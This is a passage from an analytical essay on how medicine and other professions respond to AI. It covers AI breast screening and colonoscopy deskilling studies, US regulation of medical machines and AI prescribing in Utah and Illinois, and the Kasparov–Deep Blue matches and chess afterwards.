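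The main result is that sensitivity, the share of women with breast cancer whose cancer the screening finds, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. AI would therefore find 67 more cancers among every 1,000 women who have the disease. But few of the women who attend screening have cancer. Radiologists found cancer in 6.4 of every 1,000 women they screened with AI and 5.0 without it, so about 700 women had to be screened with AI to find one more cancer. There were no more false alarms with AI than without it, which matters because a false alarm can lead to a biopsy and weeks of fear.

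To measure sensitivity, researchers also have to count the cancers that screening missed. They do this by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The counts in the trial were:

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the trial | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
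| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All known cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 338 ÷ 420 = 80.5% | 262 ÷ 355 = 73.8% |

In the fourth row, the AI group has 65 more known cancer cases in total than the other group. Women were assigned to the groups at random, so about the same number in each should have had cancer. The most likely explanation is that some cancers in the other group had gone unnoticed and had not yet caused symptoms.

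This makes the figure of 67 hard to interpret. If most of the unnoticed cancers were dangerous, ordinary screening missed more than its 73.8% sensitivity implies, and AI's real advantage is larger than 67 per 1,000. If many of them would never have caused harm, AI led to overdiagnosis, a well-known problem when screening becomes more sensitive, and some women had surgery they didn't need. Of the 76 additional cancers that radiologists found with AI, 53 were invasive, meaning that they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue. The other 23 had not, and some such cancers never do. The large share of invasive cancers is fairly reassuring, but it doesn't rule out overdiagnosis.

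Interval cancers are a better guide to whether women benefit, because they did cause trouble and tend to be aggressive. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% lower. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance, and the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show that AI was not appreciably worse on this measure, and the trial did show that.

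Even a clear fall in interval cancers would not prove that women live longer. Suppose a woman will die of breast cancer at 70 whatever her doctors do. If they find it when she is 65, she survives five years after diagnosis, and if they find it at 62, she survives eight. The survival figures improve, but she still dies at 70, and the only difference is that she knows about the cancer for three more years. Earlier treatment often helps, which is why countries screen for breast cancer, but only counting deaths over many years would show how many lives the additional detection saves.

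On present evidence, women in a breast screening programme like Sweden's have good reason to want AI used in it. Interim results also showed that radiologists had 44% less reading to do, which matters to women in places with too few radiologists to read scans promptly.

### Whether doctors lose their skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. AI can now draw a box around anything suspicious in the video. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

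Budzyń, Romańczyk, Romańczyk and others (2025) studied what happens to this skill once doctors get used to having AI help. Four Polish centres began to use AI around the end of 2021, and their doctors then did some colonoscopies with it and some without. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its arrival and the three months after. All 19 endoscopists were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

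Before AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. HMP Global Learning Network gives a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, and reports that the association between AI's arrival and the lower rate remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

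A six-point drop could be serious. A large American study in 2014 found that each additional point on a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of the patient later developing bowel cancer. If the same relationship held here, patients having a colonoscopy without AI would face a risk about 20% higher than before. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study that found the drop, told Rogelberg (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

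But this was an observational study, and the researchers did not randomly assign who got AI or when. The four centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the second period may also have differed from the earlier ones in ways that age and sex don't capture.

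In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined *with* AI, compared with 28.4% unaided a few months before. By contrast, a 2024 review that pooled 44 randomised trials found a detection rate of about 45% with AI and 37% without. Either AI didn't help in these Polish centres, or something else lowered detection with and without it, such as patients with fewer adenomas or less time for each procedure. If it was something else, it probably explains part of the six-point drop as well.

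Other researchers have since reported results that look better for AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, treats a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that doctors who use AI for colonoscopies learn from it over time. This is plausible too, since a box around a flat, pale growth can teach a doctor who was about to miss it what to look for. I think both effects could occur, with some doctors learning from the boxes while others stop looking until one appears.

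If both the Polish drop and the pooled trials are right, AI raises the detection rate by eight points when it is on, and the rate falls by six points when it is off. Patients as a whole then benefit as long as doctors use AI in more than about 43% of colonoscopies, because 0.43 × 8 is roughly 0.57 × 6. The figures come from different countries and kinds of patient, so the threshold is only a rough illustration. It still shows that deskilling hurts patients most when a hospital uses AI some of the time, or when the system breaks down. Patients lose much less at a clinic that has AI in every room. That clinic would still need doctors who can notice when the AI is wrong, and new doctors who trained with AI may never have had the skill that the Polish endoscopists seem to have lost.

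The colonoscopy study is weak evidence for the Association for Human Mathematics' prediction that mathematicians will lose skill too, because spotting a growth on a video is very different from finding a proof.

### Which objections hold up

Doctors are right that some uses of AI are unproven. No study here followed patients whom an AI had diagnosed and treated without a doctor, and Bean and colleagues give a reason to expect trouble when patients describe their own symptoms. A doctor who opposes letting MAI-DxO run an emergency department today is asking for the kind of evidence we would ask of a new drug.

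The same objection is much weaker against AI in breast screening, which has been tested in a randomised trial of 106,000 women. Hospitals replaced film mammograms with digital ones without waiting for a trial that counted deaths, so it's hard to see why doctors should insist on one for AI. AI should also be compared with doctors as they are. Physicians got 47% of the more typical emergency cases right in Microsoft's simulation. Real doctors have more information than the simulation provided, but they miss things too, and patients are harmed by those mistakes while everyone waits for better evidence.

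Loss of unaided skill is a reasonable worry, but hospitals can reduce the risk. They could have doctors do some colonoscopies without AI, track their detection rates in those, and step in when a doctor's rate falls. Some patients would then get an examination that is probably less thorough, and hospitals should tell them so. Simulators or recorded videos might maintain the skill without affecting patients' examinations. Hospitals can take these steps and still use AI, and a doctor who cites the Polish study as a reason to keep AI out would also have to account for the trials in which AI found more adenomas.

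This evidence doesn't support refusing all medical AI. That would mean missing the additional cancers found in Sweden and making the errors avoided in Nairobi, all because of doubts about other tools used for other jobs. Doctors who want better evidence are also best placed to produce it. The study planned at Beth Israel Deaconess can't go ahead unless some physicians agree to take part, because they will independently assess the same patients as MAI-DxO.

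## How medicine has used its power to refuse machines

The physicians at Beth Israel Deaconess can decline to take part in Microsoft's study, just as a mathematician can decline to help OpenAI. But licensing laws also let doctors keep a machine from patients who want to use it. Most of the well-documented disputes come from the United States, where the states license doctors and the federal government regulates medical devices.

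### What a machine needs before it can act alone

Every American state requires a licence to prescribe, and these laws assume a human holder, according to *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a briefing by the law firm Quarles. Scope-of-practice rules set out what each kind of licence allows. In many states a nurse practitioner can prescribe without a doctor, while a pharmacist can usually dispense tablets but can't renew the prescription. Software that could renew prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets has no licence, so a licensed person has to approve each renewal and is legally responsible for the decision.

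The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress exempted certain programs that advise clinicians, as long as the clinician can see the reasons for the advice and doesn't have to rely on it. Programs that advise patients directly don't qualify. This gives companies a strong reason to leave the final decision to a doctor, whether or not that is best for patients.

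Liability also gives hospitals a reason to keep doctors involved. If a doctor approves a bad renewal, the patient can sue the doctor, and malpractice insurers know how to price that risk. If software acts alone, it is much less clear whom the patient can sue, and a hospital may not want to take that legal risk.

American insurers mostly pay for doctors' services according to a list of billing codes owned and maintained by the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation. A service without a code can be legal and still lose money for every clinic that offers it.

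A machine can get past all of these barriers. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic damage and decides, without a doctor reading the images, whether the patient should see an eye specialist. Its maker took out malpractice insurance, and a billing code followed in 2021. Eye specialists had little to lose, because many people with diabetes weren't having their eyes examined, and the software refers those with damage to a specialist.

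### Arrow, Friedman and Abbott

Economists have long disagreed about why medicine has these rules. Kenneth Arrow's *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963) explained the unusual features of the medical industry as adaptations to uncertainty about who will fall ill and whether treatment will work. Unlike someone buying bread, a patient often can't tell whether a surgeon's advice was good even afterwards, since they might have recovered anyway. The surgeon who gives the advice also sells the operation. Arrow thought that licensing, codes of ethics and the expectation that doctors put patients first all help patients trust doctors whose advice they can't check.

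Arrow knew that licensing also limits the supply of doctors, but he cautioned against seeing it as merely a ruse to raise their incomes, according to *Public Health Classics*, a commentary on the article. He also didn't think every such arrangement works, and an essay on Econlib stresses his view that they sometimes make matters worse.

Milton Friedman was far more suspicious in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Under certification, he explained, only people who pass a state test may call themselves doctors, but anyone may treat a willing patient. Under licensure, treating a patient without a licence is an offence. Since certification already tells patients who is qualified, the usual argument for licensure is that patients would choose badly even with that information. Friedman called this "a strictly paternalistic argument that has little or no appeal" (quoted in Healthcare Economist).

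Friedman also noticed that the demand for licensing nearly always comes from members of the occupation rather than its customers. He thought the AMA had used its influence over medical schools to keep doctors scarce and well paid. In one of his examples, summarised by Shortform, medical associations pressed states during the Depression to make it harder for foreign doctors to practise. Foreign doctors were no less competent than they had been in the 1920s, but American doctors had more reason to fear competition from them.

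Both accounts can be true of the same rule. After Abraham Flexner's critical report in 1910, dozens of weak American medical schools closed, including five of the seven that trained Black doctors. Patients got better-trained doctors but fewer of them, and some communities lost most of their doctors.

In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott examines how occupations come to control particular tasks. Abbott thinks they compete in the law, in public opinion and in the workplace for "jurisdiction", or accepted control over a kind of problem. These contests often end with one occupation working under another's direction, as nurses have long worked under doctors. When work becomes routine, it is hard for a profession to keep control of it. The profession can respond by using its abstract knowledge to redefine its real work, as Yu Deng expects mathematicians to do.

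These accounts lead to different expectations about AI. On Arrow's account, restrictions make sense as long as patients can't tell good software from bad. That reason should weaken once somebody trustworthy has tested the software, which is in some ways easier than testing a doctor because the same version can work through thousands of cases. But on his account patients also need an adviser who acts in their interest, and a high test score doesn't show that a company's chatbot does.

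Friedman's account implies that doctors will welcome AI that saves them time or sends them patients, and will oppose AI that replaces them, however good the evidence for it is. So far this fits quite well. An AMA survey found that 72% of physicians used AI in their practice in 2026, up from 48% a year earlier, according to Medical Economics. Meanwhile, the AMA campaigns against AI that works without physicians.

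Abbott's account suggests that doctors will accept AI as a subordinate and describe their own job in terms of what AI can't yet do. The American Medical Association, in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), accepts that medicine must evolve with technology, and presents physicians as adapting to new tools while keeping the core responsibilities that define their profession. This is very close to what Abbott would expect. The association's description might also be correct, even if it serves physicians' interests.

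### The rise and fall of Sedasys

The best-known American attempt to replace a medical specialist with a machine began with colonoscopies. Many patients like to be sedated for them with propofol, which works within a minute or so and wears off quickly. Slightly too much can stop a person breathing, and no drug reverses its effect. The FDA-approved instructions therefore call for someone trained in general anesthesia to give it. Gastroenterologists who wanted to use propofol usually brought in an anesthesiologist. Without one, they could give older, slower sedatives with a nurse's help.

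Ethicon Endo-Surgery, part of Johnson & Johnson, built Sedasys to give the sedative propofol without an anesthesiologist. It monitored the patient's oxygen, breathing and heartbeat, and asked them through an earpiece to squeeze a handset. If they didn't respond, or their oxygen fell, it reduced or stopped the drug. Newspapers reported that it would cost about $150 a procedure, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anesthesiologist.

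The FDA gave the application expedited review in April 2008, according to its later approval summary, FDA (2013). In May 2009 a panel of outside advisers backed approval, provided that a team of three was present whenever anyone used the machine, according to Pink Sheet's *J&J Appeals FDA "Not-Approvable" Letter For Sedasys Sedation System*. The FDA rejected the application anyway, as AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reported in spring 2010.

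The American Society of Anesthesiologists had argued for this outcome. It said the machine lacked safety data, was limited in how it measured oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide, and could not prevent or manage a loss of consciousness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*. These were serious objections. A patient who drifts from moderate sedation into unconsciousness may need somebody to hold their airway open, and Sedasys could only stop the drug and sound an alarm.

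The FDA also wanted the machine compared with anesthesiologists. Johnson & Johnson's main trial, with about 1,000 patients, had compared it with gastroenterologists who gave the older sedatives themselves. The company protested that the agency had never mentioned adding anesthesiologists to the control group before it rejected the device, according to Becker's ASC's *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative*. Both comparisons are useful. Patients who would otherwise have an anesthesiologist need to know whether the machine is as safe as one, but for patients who would get the older sedatives, it only has to be better than those.

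Ethicon appealed, then withdrew the appeal in late 2011, and the FDA cancelled the planned hearing (FDA, 2011). The two sides had reached an agreement, and the company received a favourable letter in March 2012, according to FDAnews' *J&J's Persistence With Sedasys Pays Off With Approvable Letter* (2012). The FDA approved Sedasys on 3 May 2013, but only for light to moderate sedation of fairly healthy adults during colonoscopies and examinations of the upper gut. Clinics also had to have an anesthesia professional immediately available.

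Even so, the company had high hopes. Citeline's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS* put the potential market at 15 million procedures a year in the United States. Sales began in October 2014. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* lists a Class 1 recall in May 2015, the FDA's category for faults that could cause serious injury or death. Ethicon also ended a study of how staff responded to the machine's alarms after enrolling 51 patients, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*. AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* reported that Ethicon took the machine off the market in March 2016, when only a handful of clinics had it.

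Anesthesiologists' opposition was one of several reasons reported for the end of Sedasys. A company insider blamed weak sales, according to Becker's ASC's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system*, which also reports "tremendous pushback" from anesthesiologists and a wider restructuring at Johnson & Johnson. Ethicon denied that safety played any part and said it wanted to invest in faster-growing products. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study*, a US government survey of failed innovations, gives lack of demand as the root cause, and lists under it both the anesthesiologists' opposition and the small number of procedures the machine could do.

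Sedasys was probably withdrawn because it sold poorly, and the way insurers paid for sedation may explain the poor sales better than anesthesiologists' opposition does. Insurers generally paid an anesthesiologist separately, but the fee for a colonoscopy already included any moderate sedation by the gastroenterologist. A clinic that switched to Sedasys would have had to cover its $150 cost per procedure out of that fixed fee, while the insurer kept the savings. Some gastroenterology practices even employed their own anesthesia staff and made money on them. The people who chose the equipment would therefore have had little reason to buy Sedasys even without the opposition.

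Opposition still mattered, because it contributed to four years of delay and probably to the conditions on the approval. Those conditions reduced the savings, since a clinic had to keep an anesthesia professional nearby even when it didn't use one. The harm to patients seems modest, because they could still have propofol with an anesthesiologist or do without it. Most of the loss was money, which people paid through their insurance premiums.

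### When a board may shut out competitors

Anesthesiologists had to persuade the FDA, but some professions can act directly through boards that their own members run. The US Supreme Court considered the limits on such boards' power in a case about teeth whitening.

North Carolina's dental board was made up of six dentists, a dental hygienist and a member of the public (Faegre Drinker, 2015). Dentists in the state had begun to whiten teeth, and by 2003 people who weren't dentists were doing it for much less (CaseBriefsCo, *North Carolina State Board Of Dental Examiners v. FTC*). The board sent them at least 47 letters ordering them to stop (JD Supra). The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) noted that few of the dentists' complaints to the board mentioned harm to customers and most were about low prices.

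American antitrust law forbids competitors to combine to shut out a rival. Since a 1943 case, *Parker v. Brown*, the law has not applied to restrictions that a state itself imposes, and the board argued that it was part of the state. The court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that when people who practise an occupation control the board that regulates it, the board is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not be a competitor in the same market. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought it was enough that North Carolina's legislature had created the board and given it the job.

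Under the ruling, a state legislature can still reserve teeth whitening for dentists by passing a law, and a board can still act against a dangerous practice if a disinterested official can overrule it. The ruling left lower courts to decide how much official review is enough, as the Heritage Foundation's *North Carolina Dental Board and the Reform of State-Sponsored Protectionism* explains. A medical board with a majority of practising doctors would therefore take a legal risk if it ordered a company to shut down its AI software without that kind of review. Doctors who want to keep AI out face less legal risk if they ask the legislature to do it.

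### AI therapy in Illinois

Illinois legislators voted unanimously to ban AI therapy, according to OPEN MINDS's *Eyes On AI*, and the governor signed the ban in August 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* requires a licensed professional to conduct any therapy offered to the public, including through AI. That professional may use AI for scheduling, billing and, with safeguards, notes, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions, talk with clients as a therapist would, or detect their emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

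The act's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI. *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025) quotes an unusually frank official statement that the law was also designed for "protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioural health providers.

People seeking therapy need protection because they may be suicidal or delusional, and they are badly placed to judge whether a chatbot is making them worse. This is a strong form of Arrow's argument. But the act provides no way for an AI therapist to become legal in Illinois, however good the trial evidence for it. A 2025 trial at Dartmouth found that a purpose-built chatbot reduced symptoms of depression compared with a waiting list.

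The act also exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. Someone in Illinois who can't afford a therapist can therefore still confide in a general-purpose chatbot, probably legally, but can't use a product designed and tested for therapy. That could leave some of the people the act is meant to protect with the worse tool.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

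Utah, by contrast, lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy waive state laws for companies with promising AI. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with one such company, Doctronic, as the first American programme to let an AI system take part legally in decisions about renewing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The pilot covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

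Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) describes how a patient confirms that they are in Utah, names the drug and a pharmacy, uploads identification and a selfie, and pays $4. The chatbot asks about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then renews the prescription or passes the patient to a doctor who works for Doctronic.

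Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, learned about the state's AI prescription pilot from the news. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that 11 board members wrote to the state asking it to halt the pilot, because drugs can have side effects or interact with each other. Smith took the reply to mean "no, you don't have a say in it". *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the state refused to stop the pilot.

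The board mainly argued that a renewal is also a chance to reassess the patient. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, gives the example of a blood test result that should lead a doctor to change or stop a drug. A chatbot that sees only pharmacy data could miss it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to patients' health records. It sets out the advantages, then compares them with what clinicians around the country usually know when they renew a prescription. The comparison is sensible because busy doctors often renew without seeing the patient, though a patient's own doctor at least has the record.

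The evidence for Doctronic was thin when the pilot began. In the company's own study, its AI agreed with clinicians' diagnoses in four out of five urgent-care cases and with their treatment plans in 99%, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). These results are encouraging, but deciding how to treat a new sore throat is a different task from noticing that a patient should stop taking a drug they have used for years.

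Utah has been more cautious in practice than the headlines suggest. According to Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, a licensed practitioner was still approving every renewal in early November, although in July the company had expected to move to full automation soon. The pilot's biggest weakness is its oversight board, which ABC News reports is made up of five AI specialists, none of them doctors. The teeth-whitening case shows why a state shouldn't let a profession judge its own competitors, but Utah could have taken advice from doctors without giving them a veto.

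It is also unclear whether the state had the authority to do this alone. Doctronic's executives see their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Some experts think the AI is a medical device, which would need the FDA's permission, and the executives wouldn't say whether they had asked for that permission. The FDA has said it hasn't authorised any AI chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*.

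### Bills to license AI itself

Utah waived its licensing laws for one company. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wants states to give AI its own licence. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced versions of its model bill in 2026, but neither passed. Iowa Public Radio (2026) reported that Cicero's lobbyist was the only person to speak in favour at the Iowa hearing, arguing that AI could help places short of doctors. A lobbyist for independent physicians wanted a trained human to act as a safety check on models that are still very new.

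Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the September version of the bill. A company gets a two-year provisional licence, then a full one if its AI does at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state hasn't decided on the provisional licence within 90 days, the company gets it automatically on its own sworn statement. Any rule that materially restricts what the AI may do needs a two-thirds vote of an advisory board. The bill also caps some of the damages patients can claim from certain companies.

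The summary of an earlier draft, the Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), has a finding headed "Anti-Protectionism" that says states must not use regulation to protect the incomes of human practitioners. That would be a good principle if the bill applied it to everyone, but a cap on damages protects the incomes of AI companies.

Idaho's version also displeased people who normally dislike professional monopolies. *House Bill 945* (Miller, 2026), a review for an Idaho free-market group, rated it minus six, partly because it would create a new structure of regulation. Friedman might have agreed, since it would have given the state another kind of licence to issue.

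A bill in Congress from Representative David Schweikert would let AI count as a prescriber where a state authorises it and the FDA approves it, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). It went to a committee in January 2025. Most of the activity is in the states, where legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026. Tanner reports that 33 of these had become law in 22 states by the end of July. AI companies are lobbying for a single national licence instead, according to Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*.

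### What doctors and nurses ask for

One American Medical Association (AMA) policy says AI tools must work within a physician-led team and at the treating physician's direction, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. Taken literally, this rules out an AI acting alone, however well it performs. In March 2026, AMA members proposed *Resolution 1*, which called for model laws against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing, and against independent licences for AI "providers".

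In October, however, the AMA published a framework for AI that takes over clinical functions, which Nonalgorithmic compares with the Cicero bill. The AMA argues that an AI should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it by performing well. It would authorise an AI system for a defined task, and a footnote distinguishes this from a licence to practise medicine. It wants developers to answer for what they build, hospitals for how they use it, and doctors for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise. This is much better than the earlier policy because it gives companies a standard to meet.

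Nurses' unions have concentrated on the workplace, since hospitals usually decide which software nurses use. National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, wants employers to show that AI is safe before they introduce it and to let nurses override it. Its members protested outside a Kaiser Permanente hospital in San Francisco in 2024 with the slogan "Trust nurses, not AI". In 2023, The Wall Street Journal described a case in which a cancer nurse in California received an alert that a patient might have sepsis. She thought the alert was wrong but drew the patient's blood anyway, because the hospital's rules required it unless a doctor agreed to overrule the software.

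A nurse's right to override a machine, like a doctor's final say, can help or harm patients. Hospitals could find out which happens more often by recording overrides and their outcomes.

Nurses have also won legal protection for their title in Oregon, which has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title since January 2026. Like Friedman's certification, the law stops a company from passing off software as a nurse but doesn't stop the software from doing useful work. The AMA similarly wants Congress to bar AI tools from presenting themselves as licensed clinicians. These rules are easy to defend because patients lose nothing by knowing what they are talking to.

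### Telling the two kinds of protection apart

Motives are a poor guide to whether a restriction is justified. An anesthesiologist who stands to lose income from a sedation machine can still sincerely believe it is dangerous, and may be right. Better questions are what evidence would make the objectors drop their opposition and whether they hold their own work to the same standard.

The dental board fails this test badly. It wrote to people telling them to stop whitening teeth because they weren't dentists, so evidence that they did it safely would not have helped them. The anesthesiologists do much better, because they named particular faults in Sedasys that the company could have answered with data or a better machine. The demand to compare Sedasys with anesthesiologists is harder to defend as a condition for every patient, since many were already being sedated without an anesthesiologist.

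Utah's medical board asked for a pause and gave a clinical reason, which is a reasonable use of a profession's knowledge. Its case would be stronger if it could show how often doctors actually reassess patients when they renew a prescription. Illinois's law responds to a real danger to vulnerable people, but it fails because it has no expiry date and no standard that an AI could meet. The state could fix this by allowing supervised trials. The Cicero bill fails because it is too lenient, since a company could get its first licence without anybody having checked its evidence.

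Some restrictions work only in the patient's favour. By August 2025 six states required a physician or other qualified professional to review a decision by a health insurer's software to refuse a claim before it took effect, according to Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025). Doctors benefit too, because they get paid when the insurer approves treatment. But the rule applies only to refusals, so software can still approve care without human review. The rule may raise premiums a little.

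A profession can also misuse the test by asking for evidence that nobody could produce in a reasonable time. The best check is to compare that demand with the evidence its members required of themselves the last time they changed how they worked. Around 1990, American surgeons switched to keyhole surgery for removing gallbladders in just a few years. There had been very few randomised trials, and bile duct injuries rose while surgeons learned the technique. Most patients were still better off because they recovered much faster. If doctors who accepted that now ask an AI company for twenty years of data on deaths, they are probably protecting their work.

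## What happened to chess after Deep Blue

No licensing law protected chess players when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in May 1997. The match was less conclusive than people often imply when they cite it to show that a machine can overtake humans at an activity without ending it. Later machines ended some kinds of chess.

### The two matches

Garry Kasparov, world champion since 1985, first played IBM's Deep Blue over six games in Philadelphia in February 1996. He lost the opening game, the first time a reigning champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. He then studied the program's weaknesses, won three of the remaining games and drew two, taking the match 4–2. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) recall in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that most experts expected him to win the rematch easily.

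The rematch ran from 3 to 11 May 1997 in a Manhattan office building. The players sat on the 35th floor. Up to 500 people, most of whom had paid $25, watched on screens in a ground-level auditorium. Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue the second. They drew the next three, and Deep Blue won the sixth to take the match 3.5–2.5.

A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead. Suppose White can either capture a bishop or make a quiet rook move. The capture gains three pawns' worth of material, but if Black can reply by winning White's queen, worth nine, White ends up six pawns behind. If Black's best reply to the rook move leaves White half a pawn ahead, White should move the rook. The program compares Black's replies in the same way, then White's answers to them, and so on. The number of positions soon becomes unmanageable, so at some depth the program has to stop and estimate who is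 better.

Deep Blue did both parts of this on special hardware, described in *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001). Thirty ordinary processors handled the first few moves of each line, then passed the resulting positions to 480 purpose-built chess chips. Each chip could examine at least two million positions a second. The commonly quoted total of 200 million a second was typical of quiet positions, while the average over longer searches in the match was 126 million. At that rate, Deep Blue could examine about 23 billion positions in three minutes, enough to look at every possible sequence for roughly six moves by each side, and further where the moves were forced.

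The chips evaluated a position by adding up scores for some 8,000 features, such as trapped pieces or an exposed king. People had chosen these features, and the team spent most of the time between the two matches designing and adjusting them with help from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Some of the new features addressed specific mistakes Deep Blue had made against Kasparov in 1996.

### Game 2, game 6 and the charge of cheating

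In game 2 Deep Blue could have brought its queen forward to win material. After calculating for about 15 minutes instead of the usual three, it played a quiet bishop move that left Kasparov with no counterplay. He eventually resigned. Within hours, players on the internet found that he could have drawn by giving check repeatedly. His team told him at lunch the next day, after he had drunk a glass of wine.

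Kasparov could not understand how a machine could find that bishop move and then miss an easy draw, and he suggested that a person had intervened. Schaeffer and Plaat's simpler explanation is that the program could search far enough ahead to find that the queen move would give Kasparov good play for the material, but the draw was a few moves beyond its search. They also point out that Kasparov missed the draw himself.

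Game 6 lasted 19 moves. On his seventh, Kasparov pushed a pawn that allowed Deep Blue to sacrifice a knight for a winning attack, in an opening whose dangers were well known. Schaeffer and Plaat thought at the time that he had played two moves in the wrong order. According to a review reposted by West (2017), Kasparov instead says in his 2017 book *Deep Thinking* that he expected Deep Blue to retreat the knight, because computers tended to avoid speculative sacrifices. But its programmers had added the sacrifice to its prepared opening moves either the day before or a few weeks earlier.

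The same review reports that Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster who worked for IBM, admitted the company had replaced Kasparov's security guard with a Russian speaker and so learned what Kasparov told his assistants after games. That was underhand, but it doesn't show that a person chose any of Deep Blue's moves. Jonathan Schaeffer, reviewing the book for a general audience in *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine* (2017), notes that Kasparov apologises in several places. Kasparov now answers "no" when people ask whether Deep Blue cheated.

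Kasparov was still angry about how IBM had behaved during and after the match. During the match it refused to give him printouts of Deep Blue's calculations, though it later put them online. He challenged the company to ten more games under an independent organiser, but IBM retired the machine instead. It had little to gain from playing again. The company valued the free publicity at $500 million, and according to strategy+business' *The Sore Loser and the Supercomputer*, Kasparov argues that the win added $11.4 billion to its share value in just over a week.

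Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played the better chess but missed his chances, and that six games therefore did not prove that computers had overtaken people. Results over the next few years support them. In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, by then world champion, drew an eight-game match with the program Deep Fritz, and in 2003 Kasparov drew with Deep Junior. Kramnik then lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz in 2006, and no world champion has played a serious match on level terms against a top engine since. In 2009 a program running on a mobile phone won a strong tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. The late 2000s are therefore a better starting date than 1997 for the period when anyone could own a program that played better than the world champion.

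### Who plays, who watches and who gets paid

Chess neither collapsed nor boomed after 1997. The United States Chess Federation had somewhat over 80,000 members in the late 1990s and has more than 100,000 now, but US population growth of about a quarter accounts for most of the increase. The international federation, FIDE, lists many times more rated players than it did then. Much of that growth comes from FIDE lowering the minimum rating for listing in steps, until it reached 1000, about the level of a keen beginner, in 2012.

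Chess boomed in 2020. Between March and August, Twitch viewers watched about 41 million hours of it, roughly four times as many as in the previous six months, as people stuck at home found grandmasters who were good at talking while they played. In October Netflix released *The Queen's Gambit*, a drama about an orphan who becomes a chess champion, and said 62 million households had watched at least some of it within four weeks. About 2.8 million people joined Chess.com, the largest chess site, in November alone. The site passed 100 million accounts in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025, though many accounts are idle and some people have several.

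Engines can't explain a jump in interest in chess that came more than ten years after they became unbeatable. Lockdowns, streaming and television explain it much better, and *The Queen's Gambit* is set in the 1950s and 1960s, when no computer could have beaten its hero. Engines did help by making broadcasts easier to follow. A bar on the screen now shows the engine's estimate of who is winning, so even a weak player can tell at once that a grandmaster has blundered. The figures show that strong machines are compatible with huge interest in human chess, but not that they caused it, because nobody can rerun the last thirty years without engines.

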